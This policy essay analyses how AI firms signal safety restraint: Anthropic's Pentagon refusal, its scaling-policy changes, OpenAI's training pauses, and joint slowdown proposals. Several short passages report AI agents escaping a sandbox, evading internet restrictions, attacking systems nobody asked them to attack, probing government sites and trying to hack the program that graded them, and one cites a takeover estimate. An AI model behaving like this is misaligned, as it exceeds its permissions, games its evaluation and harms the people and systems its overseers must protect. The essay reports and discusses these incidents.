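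Hours after Hegseth's post, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that his company would supply the Pentagon's classified network. *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Altman said the contract contained the core limits Anthropic had wanted. But he said the Pentagon already reflected these principles "in law and policy", and Amodei had complained that the law on surveillance was out of date.

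eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract* reports that Altman soon conceded "we shouldn't have rushed" the announcement. He planned to amend the contract to rule out domestic surveillance of US citizens, and called the treatment of Anthropic a "very bad decision". Anthropic's refusal, or the public reaction to it, therefore seems to have moved OpenAI partway towards the same limit.

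Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the official whose memorandum had called the company "hostile", emailed Amodei about a new draft contract, saying "we are very close here". Also on 4 March, the press published an internal message in which Amodei had dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater". The next day, in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) apologised for the message's tone and offered to keep supplying the military at nominal cost until it found a replacement. Anthropic sued on 9 March.

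### The rush to Claude

*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) gives figures from the app research firm Sensor Tower. The table shows day-over-day changes in the United States.

| Measure | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads, Friday 27 February | +14% | +37% |
| Downloads, Saturday 28 February | −13% | +51% |
| Daily users, Saturday | −13% | +5% |
| Uninstalls, Saturday | +295% | – |
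| One-star reviews, Saturday | +775% | – |

Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store that Saturday, and on Monday it had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time. Some of the praise came from outside the left. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted Jennifer Huddleston of the libertarian-leaning Cato Institute, who found it "applaudable" that a company had stood up to the government for its ethics. Employees of OpenAI and Google, retired senior officers and 149 former judges later supported Anthropic in court, according to the list of filings in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

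The damage to OpenAI was smaller than the percentages suggest. ChatGPT received more than 5,000 one-star reviews on Monday 2 March, but it had more than 900 million weekly users. Its number of daily American users fell by 13 percent on Saturday and another 5 percent on Sunday, but Lee found that it was only 2 percent below the previous week's level. Much of the fall was probably the usual weekend decline.

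If Altman described his contract accurately, both firms had set similar limits, but users rewarded Anthropic, which had visibly lost something, and turned against OpenAI, which had taken its place. This fits the theory of costly signals, although few users can have compared the two contracts. Some also accused OpenAI of opportunism because Altman had supported Anthropic's position shortly before signing.

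The size of the sacrifice seems to have mattered less to the public than the drama around it. Amodei said in his statement of 26 February that Anthropic had earlier given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. By his account, that was more than the whole Pentagon agreement was worth. Cutting off those firms did not make Claude widely popular, since the app was still 124th in Apple's American store in late January.

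### Lost partners and worried investors

Government agencies began cutting off Claude within hours of Trump's order. They included the Treasury, the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security. The National Nuclear Security Administration issued stop-work orders. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic to express fear or confusion. The company told the court that the full measures could cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by half or more, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars".

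Investors had reason to worry too. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) noted that Hegseth's words, taken literally, would have forced a supplier of vital chips to stop dealing with Anthropic. Losing that supplier would have been far worse than losing a contract worth up to $200 million. Amodei knew on 26 February that Hegseth might penalise the firm's partners, so his refusal was a more costly signal than the contract's value suggests.

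Most of the threatened damage did not happen. The formal notice was narrower than Hegseth's post, and on 26 March Lin blocked the government from carrying out the measures challenged in her court. But the Pentagon had also designated Anthropic under a second law, and in April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend that designation while it heard the case. Anthropic remained shut out of Pentagon contracts but could work with other agencies.

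Some officials did not seem to share the Pentagon's stated distrust. In April Amodei had what Anthropic called "productive and constructive" talks with the White House about Mythos, a new model that could find software flaws. The National Security Agency and NASA had begun using the model, according to news reports.

### What was the government punishing?

Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The Pentagon had by then conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings users cannot inspect, and argued instead that it could no longer trust the company. Lin did not believe this, since the Pentagon had accepted the two restrictions for years and had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance. Hegseth had also threatened the label only after the dispute became public, and he applied it the day after Amodei's statement. She concluded that the government had violated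 the company's right to free speech by seeking to make "a public example" of a critic.

On Lin's reading, Anthropic might have suffered less if it had refused quietly, in which case the Pentagon could have chosen another supplier. But the publicity that provoked the government also won the approval of consumers, who would not have heard about a quiet refusal.

On 25 September the appeals court reached the opposite result by two votes to one. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court believed the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected an essential contract term, not because of the company's opinions on regulation. The judges also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once blocked tasks requested by government users. Lin had examined one such incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention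 and found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model instead of the government version.

The law in this second case defines a supply chain risk partly as manipulating a system or denying its use. The majority held that what mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court. A reputation for good intentions therefore gives a firm little protection under this law. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026)). CCIA warned that the decision created risks for any commercial firm working with the military.

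The Pentagon's defenders have a reasonable argument about reliability. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, Thayer (2026) argued that the August decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. A commander may not want to argue over a contract during an operation. But Lin had undisputed evidence that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the military had installed it. Thayer's argument gives the Pentagon a good reason to buy from another supplier, but a weaker reason to tell other companies to avoid Anthropic.

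After the appeals court's decision, Hegseth posted "Confirmed: @AnthropicAI = Supply Chain Risk". In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that American companies now risked punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in November, and Lin's ruling on the other designation remained in effect.

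### How much of the growth came from the refusal?

The weekend of 28 February resembles a natural experiment because two firms with competing products publicly made opposite decisions within about a day of each other. American downloads of Google's Gemini, which was not involved, rose by 9 percent over the same two days, compared with a usual daily rise of 2 percent. General interest in AI apps can therefore explain only a small part of Claude's gain.

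The comparison cannot isolate the effect of the refusal, because Trump's attack and OpenAI's contract followed it so closely. Claude's 37 percent rise on Friday came mostly or entirely before OpenAI's announcement, so the contract cannot explain much of it. But Trump had posted by mid-afternoon, so his attack may have contributed. Some people probably installed Claude because they disliked him, whatever they thought of autonomous weapons, and app data do not include users' political views. His attack also gave the company a lot of free publicity. A firm might gain far less by refusing a popular government, or one that accepted its decision politely.

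Claude was already rising in Apple's app store rankings before the dispute peaked. It was 42nd before Anthropic ran Super Bowl adverts in February mocking OpenAI's plan to put adverts in ChatGPT. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that it then stayed in the top ten, which would mean the dispute moved it up only a few places, but Lee reports that it climbed more than 20 places in the final week. Claude had also just gained a feature for importing history from other chatbots, which made switching easier.

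Credit card records from about 28 million American consumers also do not clearly show whether Amodei's refusal attracted subscribers. eMarketer's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* places the steepest rise in new subscribers between late January and the end of February. Most of that period came before the refusal, although newspapers were already covering the negotiations. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Sees Surge in Subscriptions* adds that the records leave out free users and the business customers who matter most to Anthropic's income.

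Anthropic's total sales grew quickly throughout the year, as these estimates of annualised revenue show. Each estimate projects a full year's revenue from the rate of sales at the time.

| Date | Annualised revenue |
|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $9 billion |
| February 2026 | $14 billion |
| April 2026 | More than $30 billion |
| Early June 2026 | $47 billion |
| End of October 2026 | $80 billion |

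The April figure comes from Quartz's *After the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the AI startup sued*, which credits the dispute with giving Anthropic "a clear moral identity" but attributes the revenue growth mostly to enterprise customers. The number of customers spending at least $1 million a year had more than doubled since February, and Claude Code, a programming tool, was a major cause. Willison's *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* gives a similar explanation for both companies' success with paying customers. If coding tools were also helping OpenAI, which took the Pentagon's contract, the refusal is not needed to explain most of Anthropic's growth.

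The gain among consumers lasted at least into the summer. The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) reported in June that the number of people paying for Claude had risen 75 percent since January. Such totals don't show how many customers who came because of the refusal stayed, or how many would have come anyway for a better product.

The company's total revenue grew by far more than it had lost. Sacra's *Anthropic*, the source of the October estimate in the table, gives actual revenue of $4.7 billion in the first quarter, $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third. Spread evenly over two years, the Pentagon agreement would have brought in at most $25 million a quarter, about 0.15 percent of third-quarter revenue. A smaller firm that depended on military contracts could not have absorbed the loss as easily.

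In court, the government cited Anthropic's rising valuation as a sign that the company had suffered little. Lin answered that her injunction had prevented the harm. The injunction also limits what other firms can learn from the sales figures, because after the first four weeks Anthropic faced only part of the punishment that Trump and Hegseth had announced. Anthropic still considered the danger serious in October, when it warned in its prospectus for selling shares to the public that government actions could cost it revenue and damage its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

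## Firms that slow or withhold development

A firm that slows its research or keeps a finished system off the market can give up far more than one that turns away a single customer, but observers may suspect that the real reason is technical trouble, a shortage of chips or a marketing plan. OpenAI, then a small research laboratory, met such suspicion in 2019 when it announced that it would not fully release a text generator it had built.

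### GPT-2 and the charge of hype

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI published samples of writing by GPT-2, a language model trained on some eight million web pages, but released only a version less than a tenth of the full size. It feared that people would use the full model to fake news stories, impersonate others or automate spam. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model that November.

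Some researchers praised OpenAI for trying out caution with GPT-2 in a field that usually published everything, while others accused it of seeking publicity. Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine learning research at Nvidia, complained that OpenAI was spreading hype and fear while preventing other scientists from reproducing its work. Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University titled a blog post *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues*. OpenAI had briefed journalists in advance, and headlines about an AI too dangerous to release made GPT-2 much better known than most research models.

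In August 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding its full model, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own model of the same size, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. When OpenAI later published the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Critics could take that as proof that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, while supporters could reply that the delay had given others time to prepare.

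OpenAI gave up little money by withholding GPT-2, because the model was not a product. In 2020 it began selling access to a successor, GPT-3, while keeping the model itself private. From then on, withholding a model protected a firm's income as well as the public, so outsiders could learn less about the firm's motives from that decision.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the GPT-2 paper, left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic in 2021. In September 2023 Anthropic promised a different kind of restraint in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy listed dangerous abilities that future models might acquire, such as helping to make biological weapons, and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic said it would pause development and release if a model was about to acquire one of these abilities before the safeguards were ready. The company called this a public commitment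 "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection.

When Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), no other AI company had published such a framework. Eleven have since done so, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the AI policy research organisation GovAI. They also point to an escape clause in the first version, which let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the policy's danger levels without equivalent measures. With several firms racing, that condition was much easier to meet.

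On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise to pause. In its announcement of the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons: its tests could not show clearly whether a model had passed a danger level, the political climate had turned against regulation, and the strictest safeguards were "very hard to meet unilaterally". One of those safeguards was protection against theft by the most capable states, which RAND had judged "currently not possible". In the policy, Anthropic added that if it fell behind it would lose its "ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit".

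According to Time, Anthropic now promises to delay development only if its leaders both consider it the leader of the AI race and think the risk of catastrophe is significant. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic will keep its existing protections whatever others do, but will adopt much stronger ones only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. It also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard that works better and costs about the same. Under the old policy, it started from a high standard and could lower it if competitors fell short.

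Williams and Freund reacted badly to the change at first but later came to accept it. They worried mainly that Anthropic had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. If Anthropic had paused, it would have given other companies and governments a credible warning that the danger was serious. Admitting in a report that the risk is too high, while continuing anyway, would not have the same effect. Williams and Freund also feared that other firms would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

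Williams and Freund concluded that it was better for a company to be honest about its limits than to leave in place a promise it would not carry out. If Anthropic had left the promise in place and used the escape clause, it would have had a reason to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. The old policy also gave it a reason not to admit that a model had reached a danger level, since that admission could have triggered a pause. Williams and Freund had never thought a pause likely, and they valued the regular risk reports that Anthropic promised instead.

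This is a reasonable defence of the new policy, but it reflects less well on the old one. Anthropic met the 2023 standard while, by its own account, it could do so at "reasonable costs". It changed the policy before it reached the levels where restraint might have required a large sacrifice, so for nearly two and a half years outsiders had no good test of whether the company would make one.

### What the broken promise cost

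A company that promises to pause development can later be accused of breaking its word. Critics could accuse Anthropic of this partly because it had promised more than its competitors. Williams and Freund report that some people lost trust in Anthropic's commitments and complained that it had let the pledge look more binding than it was. Williams and Freund agree that the company failed to correct that impression. A reader who missed the escape clause in 2023 has good reason to look for another in the new policy.

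The old policy had also benefited Anthropic. The company says the policy pushed staff to build stronger safeguards, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. It may also have helped with hiring. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates and that many joined because of some responsible practice. He asks each of them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, which then tend to take more interest in the practice.

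Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this method but sees a weakness. Applicants to Anthropic know they have to fit its culture, so they may exaggerate how much a safety practice matters to them. Rivals could then overestimate the practice's value in recruiting. Amodei does not say how many recruits came because of the promise to pause, and dropping the promise did not require Anthropic to give up those recruits.

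Customers gave little sign of caring that Anthropic had changed its scaling policy. New users began rushing to Claude within days, during the Pentagon dispute, and presumably few of them were thinking about the policy. The theory of audience costs assumes that the people who notice a broken commitment can punish whoever broke it. Those who noticed this one were mostly AI safety specialists, who had little power over Anthropic's income. Anthropic's reputation with them probably suffered more than that of a company that had never made such a promise, and they raised the broken promise again in November.

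### OpenAI stops training after an escape

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. An unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Axios described the measure as a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for completing tasks.

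OpenAI's pause was weak evidence of restraint because it followed an accident. A company that cared only about its products would also have reason to stop and repair a leak. As Jonathan Mercer's theory would predict, critics could attribute the pause to the obvious circumstances. Still, OpenAI could have tried to repair the sandbox while training continued, so its decision to stop some of the training suggests that it took the problem seriously.

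By September, Sam Altman had told a staff meeting that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. His statement followed employee resignations and widely shared warnings from former researchers. Siddiqui also noted that heavy use of the new GPT-6 Astra model had left OpenAI so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan to keep enough capacity for existing ones.

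The chip shortage gave sceptics another explanation for the pause. Training uses chips that could otherwise serve paying customers, so a firm with too few chips loses less by pausing. An insincere firm in the same position might pause too, which makes a pause less informative in Kydd's model of reassurance. But a firm that only wanted to free some chips could have cut its training quietly, without asking rivals to join it.

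### Rivals agree to slow down, and customers sue

On 12 September, Amodei published his own call for a slowdown, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), in which he gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. Second, a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, and had also tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei thought a more capable group could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

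Amodei wanted every company to behave as if the incident had happened to it. This partly answers the suspicion that firms hold back only when an accident forces them to, although Anthropic had had milder incidents of its own. Anthropic also faced internal pressure. An employee had quit over safety only days earlier, according to the New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026).

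The plan had three steps, and Anthropic took only the first on its own. It would let outside evaluators work inside the company, with much the same access as employees, to check its safety practices. The other two steps depended on other companies and on governments. Anthropic did not yet promise to slow any training, so the call itself did not reduce its lead. Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably, which also required no sacrifice from them.

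Commentators were less impressed than the rival chief executives. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) called the agreement rare but noted that other forces were still pushing the industry to speed up. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to sell shares to the public, and boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Karpf agreed that commercial competition made AI more dangerous, but he objected to letting the industry regulate itself. His argument did not depend on Amodei being insincere.

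The conservative Washington Free Beacon's *Hey Dario* (2026) told Amodei to "shut up and dribble", an insult first aimed at basketball players who talked about politics. Its editors thought he should stick to business, while Karpf wanted governments to make decisions instead of him. Anthropic could not have satisfied both critics by making a larger sacrifice.

A leading firm also has an interest in a slowdown that binds everyone, since it would keep its lead. Amodei wrote that coordination would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He meant this to reassure firms that were afraid to slow down, but a laboratory that was behind could read it as a plan to preserve the current ranking. Chinese experts made the same complaint about the United States.

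On 18 September a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported. They alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Paying customers have some reason to object if chatbot makers agree not to improve their products. But to win, the subscribers would normally have to show that the companies had made an agreement, because American courts do not treat rivals as conspirators merely for saying or doing similar things.

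Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the US government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law for safety talks. Altman thought safety work need not wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce later asked antitrust experts about a formal exemption, most opposed it but wanted clearer guidance from regulators. Until companies get such guidance, antitrust law favours unilateral restraint over a joint pause, because firms that agree to slow down together risk losing in court. A firm that slows down alone still risks falling behind its competitors.

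### OpenAI's second pause

OpenAI paused again two days after the lawsuit, from 20 September to 1 October according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models after an agent in training got round its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). KQED ran a more alarming headline, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

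The pause again followed an accident, which made it look forced. A second accident so soon after the first could also make OpenAI look less competent, even to people who approved of the pause. The company said that pausing hurt its competitive position. It resumed under new restrictions. Its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These changes are better evidence of a lasting concern with safety than the pause, since they continue to restrict the company's engineers.

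On 28 September, while the pause was still in force, OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, writing that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, the detailed, evidence-based arguments about risk that other safety-critical industries use. But OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and said nobody could yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation. Critics will find it harder to accuse a company of abandoning an aspiration than of breaking a promise, so OpenAI risks less damage to its reputation if it falls short.

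### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, an American research and campaigning group, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused Anthropic of racing to be the first to build AI that improves itself while warning against it. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, including those of the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

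The Next Web reported that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. These two groups cannot have wanted the same thing from Anthropic, but they could agree that its conduct did not match its words. Companies that talk less about safety are less exposed to this charge, even if they take greater risks, so Anthropic's caution had given its critics a standard to use against it.

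Amodei's September call for a slowdown does not seem to have deterred investors. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that the share sale raised $81 billion, the largest sum on record. The sale came more than two months after the call, so buyers knew that the company's chief executive wanted the industry to move more slowly. They may have thought a slowdown would never happen, or that a leading firm would do well even if it did.

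Twelve days after the statement, Amodei defended the company's approach, which he calls a "race to the top". He said the aim was to show that responsible practices were possible and to make other firms want to copy them, not to rush to build safe AI before others could build unsafe AI. He admitted that Anthropic could influence its rivals more if it were ahead, but also that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

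Mowshowitz replied that Anthropic was therefore running two races and encouraging others to join both. He argued that the bargain is good only if the standards at the "top" are high enough to control the danger, and he thought they were far too low. He also used Amodei's own admission against him, arguing that a company can set an example from second place. He was more even-handed about Anthropic's record, saying that it had sometimes done the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes had not, and that in other cases outside pressure had forced it to act in ways that were hard to see.

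### Six weeks and fourteen days

In the same essay, on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next generation of models from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. The company wanted at least six more weeks to improve the models' alignment and to protect their weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy them. The company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

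*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff from building more capable models to safety and security work, and that more than 100 others, including several of its most senior people, were following. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a halt to the general release of new frontier models until the company has better classifiers, the programs that detect attempts to misuse a model.

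The last measure Constantin reports is Anthropic's rule that, after training a model that goes beyond the existing frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research on later ones. Weeks earlier, the company had said it met its own threshold for AI greatly speeding up its research. Each new model is therefore valuable for research, and the better it is, the more Anthropic loses by waiting to use it. Amodei called the rule an experiment and said the wait might get longer.

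He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led its nearest rival by three months, the delay would use up about half of that lead. Amodei put the usual lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months, so six weeks would be 12 to 23 percent of that. Both calculations assume that a delay in pretraining delays the finished model by the same amount, and outsiders cannot be sure that it does.

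That assumption was the first thing readers questioned on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss the dangers of AI. When StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement there under the title *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a commenter named Archimedes asked whether it was "safety-washing". Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and want its chips for the later stages of training, in which case a gap before the next set would have come anyway. Another commenter noticed that the delay would end at about the time the new Congress met, and feared a trick.

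Others in the same discussion defended Amodei. RogerDearnaley pointed to the staff transfers, which are harder to explain as publicity. A company that secretly wanted to race would lose more by moving its best engineers than by announcing a gap in its schedule. Another reader thought Anthropic would be foolish to fake a delay, because it would risk what trust it had for very little gain. A third expected that an employee would expose a faked delay.

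The delay compares well with OpenAI's pauses as a signal because no accident came first. Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible suspicion of one had caused it. The announcement came eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, so it could not have helped to sell them. However, $81 billion in new money made the delay easier for Anthropic to afford. OpenAI had also lost about three and a half weeks that autumn to its two pauses, though the first affected only part of its training.

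Anthropic argued in February that a company should not stop while its rivals carried on, but in November it chose to slow down alone. Amodei still rejected a complete halt because he thought it would let authoritarian states build the most powerful AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

RogerDearnaley set out this logic with rough figures. If things had an 80 percent chance of going well with Anthropic moving quickly, but only a 60 percent chance with another laboratory doing so, stopping alone would be a bad bet, whereas a short delay that kept Anthropic near the front might not be. The argument depends on Anthropic's opinion of itself, and any laboratory that trusts its own judgement more than its rivals' can make the same argument. Only a day before Anthropic announced the delay, Google DeepMind had credited its latest gains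 to AI improving AI. In Gan's model of racing laboratories, one firm's slowdown can lead others to speed up.

### Who could check

Anyone can see whether a company has released a model. A halt inside the company is much harder to observe.

| Restraint | What an outsider would need to see | Who could look |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Whether OpenAI had published the full model | Anyone |
| OpenAI's two training pauses | Records of how it used its chips | Mainly its own staff |
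| Anthropic's halt to general releases | Whether new frontier models went on sale | Anyone |
| Anthropic's delay to pretraining | Chip records and earlier training plans | Staff, and perhaps evaluators working inside the company |
| Anthropic's 14-day rule | Logs of how researchers used the newest model | Staff, and perhaps evaluators working inside the company |

In October, before it announced the delay, Anthropic gave six people from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, access similar to its employees'. The company cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. METR's staff may therefore be able to find out whether Anthropic had really planned to start pretraining in November, the main thing sceptics on LessWrong wanted to know.

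OpenAI made similar arrangements after both of its pauses had ended. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI, which can remove confidential information from their reports and ask them to delay publication. These assessors could make a future pause easier to believe.

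### OpenAI's limits and Anthropic's reply

On 30 November, both companies asked for rules that would bind their rivals. Amodei proposed a federal law with five elements, including mandatory testing and a speed limit on AI that improves AI. OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits would rise as people became more confident about safety, and a laboratory would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company's reason was that a laboratory holding back alone can lose ground to its competitors.

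Firms that ask for regulation are often accused of trying to burden smaller competitors, and Amodei acknowledged in September that people had accused Anthropic of this. Some of his later proposals don't fit the accusation well. He wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he insisted that companies remain liable for harm caused by their negligence even if they had obeyed every federal rule. A firm that mainly wanted protection would probably have asked for the opposite. However, Anthropic already had evaluators inside the company, so other firms would have to change more under a law requiring them.

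OpenAI's proposal required a way to measure how capable a model is, and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the words that actually came next, so a better model has a lower score. A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. OpenAI published its own scores over time to help establish the measure.

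Anthropic replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its co-founder Jared Kaplan published the company's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. Reinforcement learning can make a model far better at programming, for example, without making it better at predicting ordinary text. If companies had to stop at a certain perplexity, they could stay within the limit and put more effort into reinforcement learning. Kaplan also thought they could easily game the measure.

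A single number is the kind of simple term that Thomas Schelling thought rivals could agree on without a treaty, but limiting one number gives each firm a reason to make progress that the number does not measure. A rival might also suspect that Anthropic objected because the measure did not suit its own models, although Anthropic made that suspicion easier to check by publishing its scores. OpenAI did not set the first threshold or say how a laboratory would pass it, so its proposal does not yet oblige anyone to stop.
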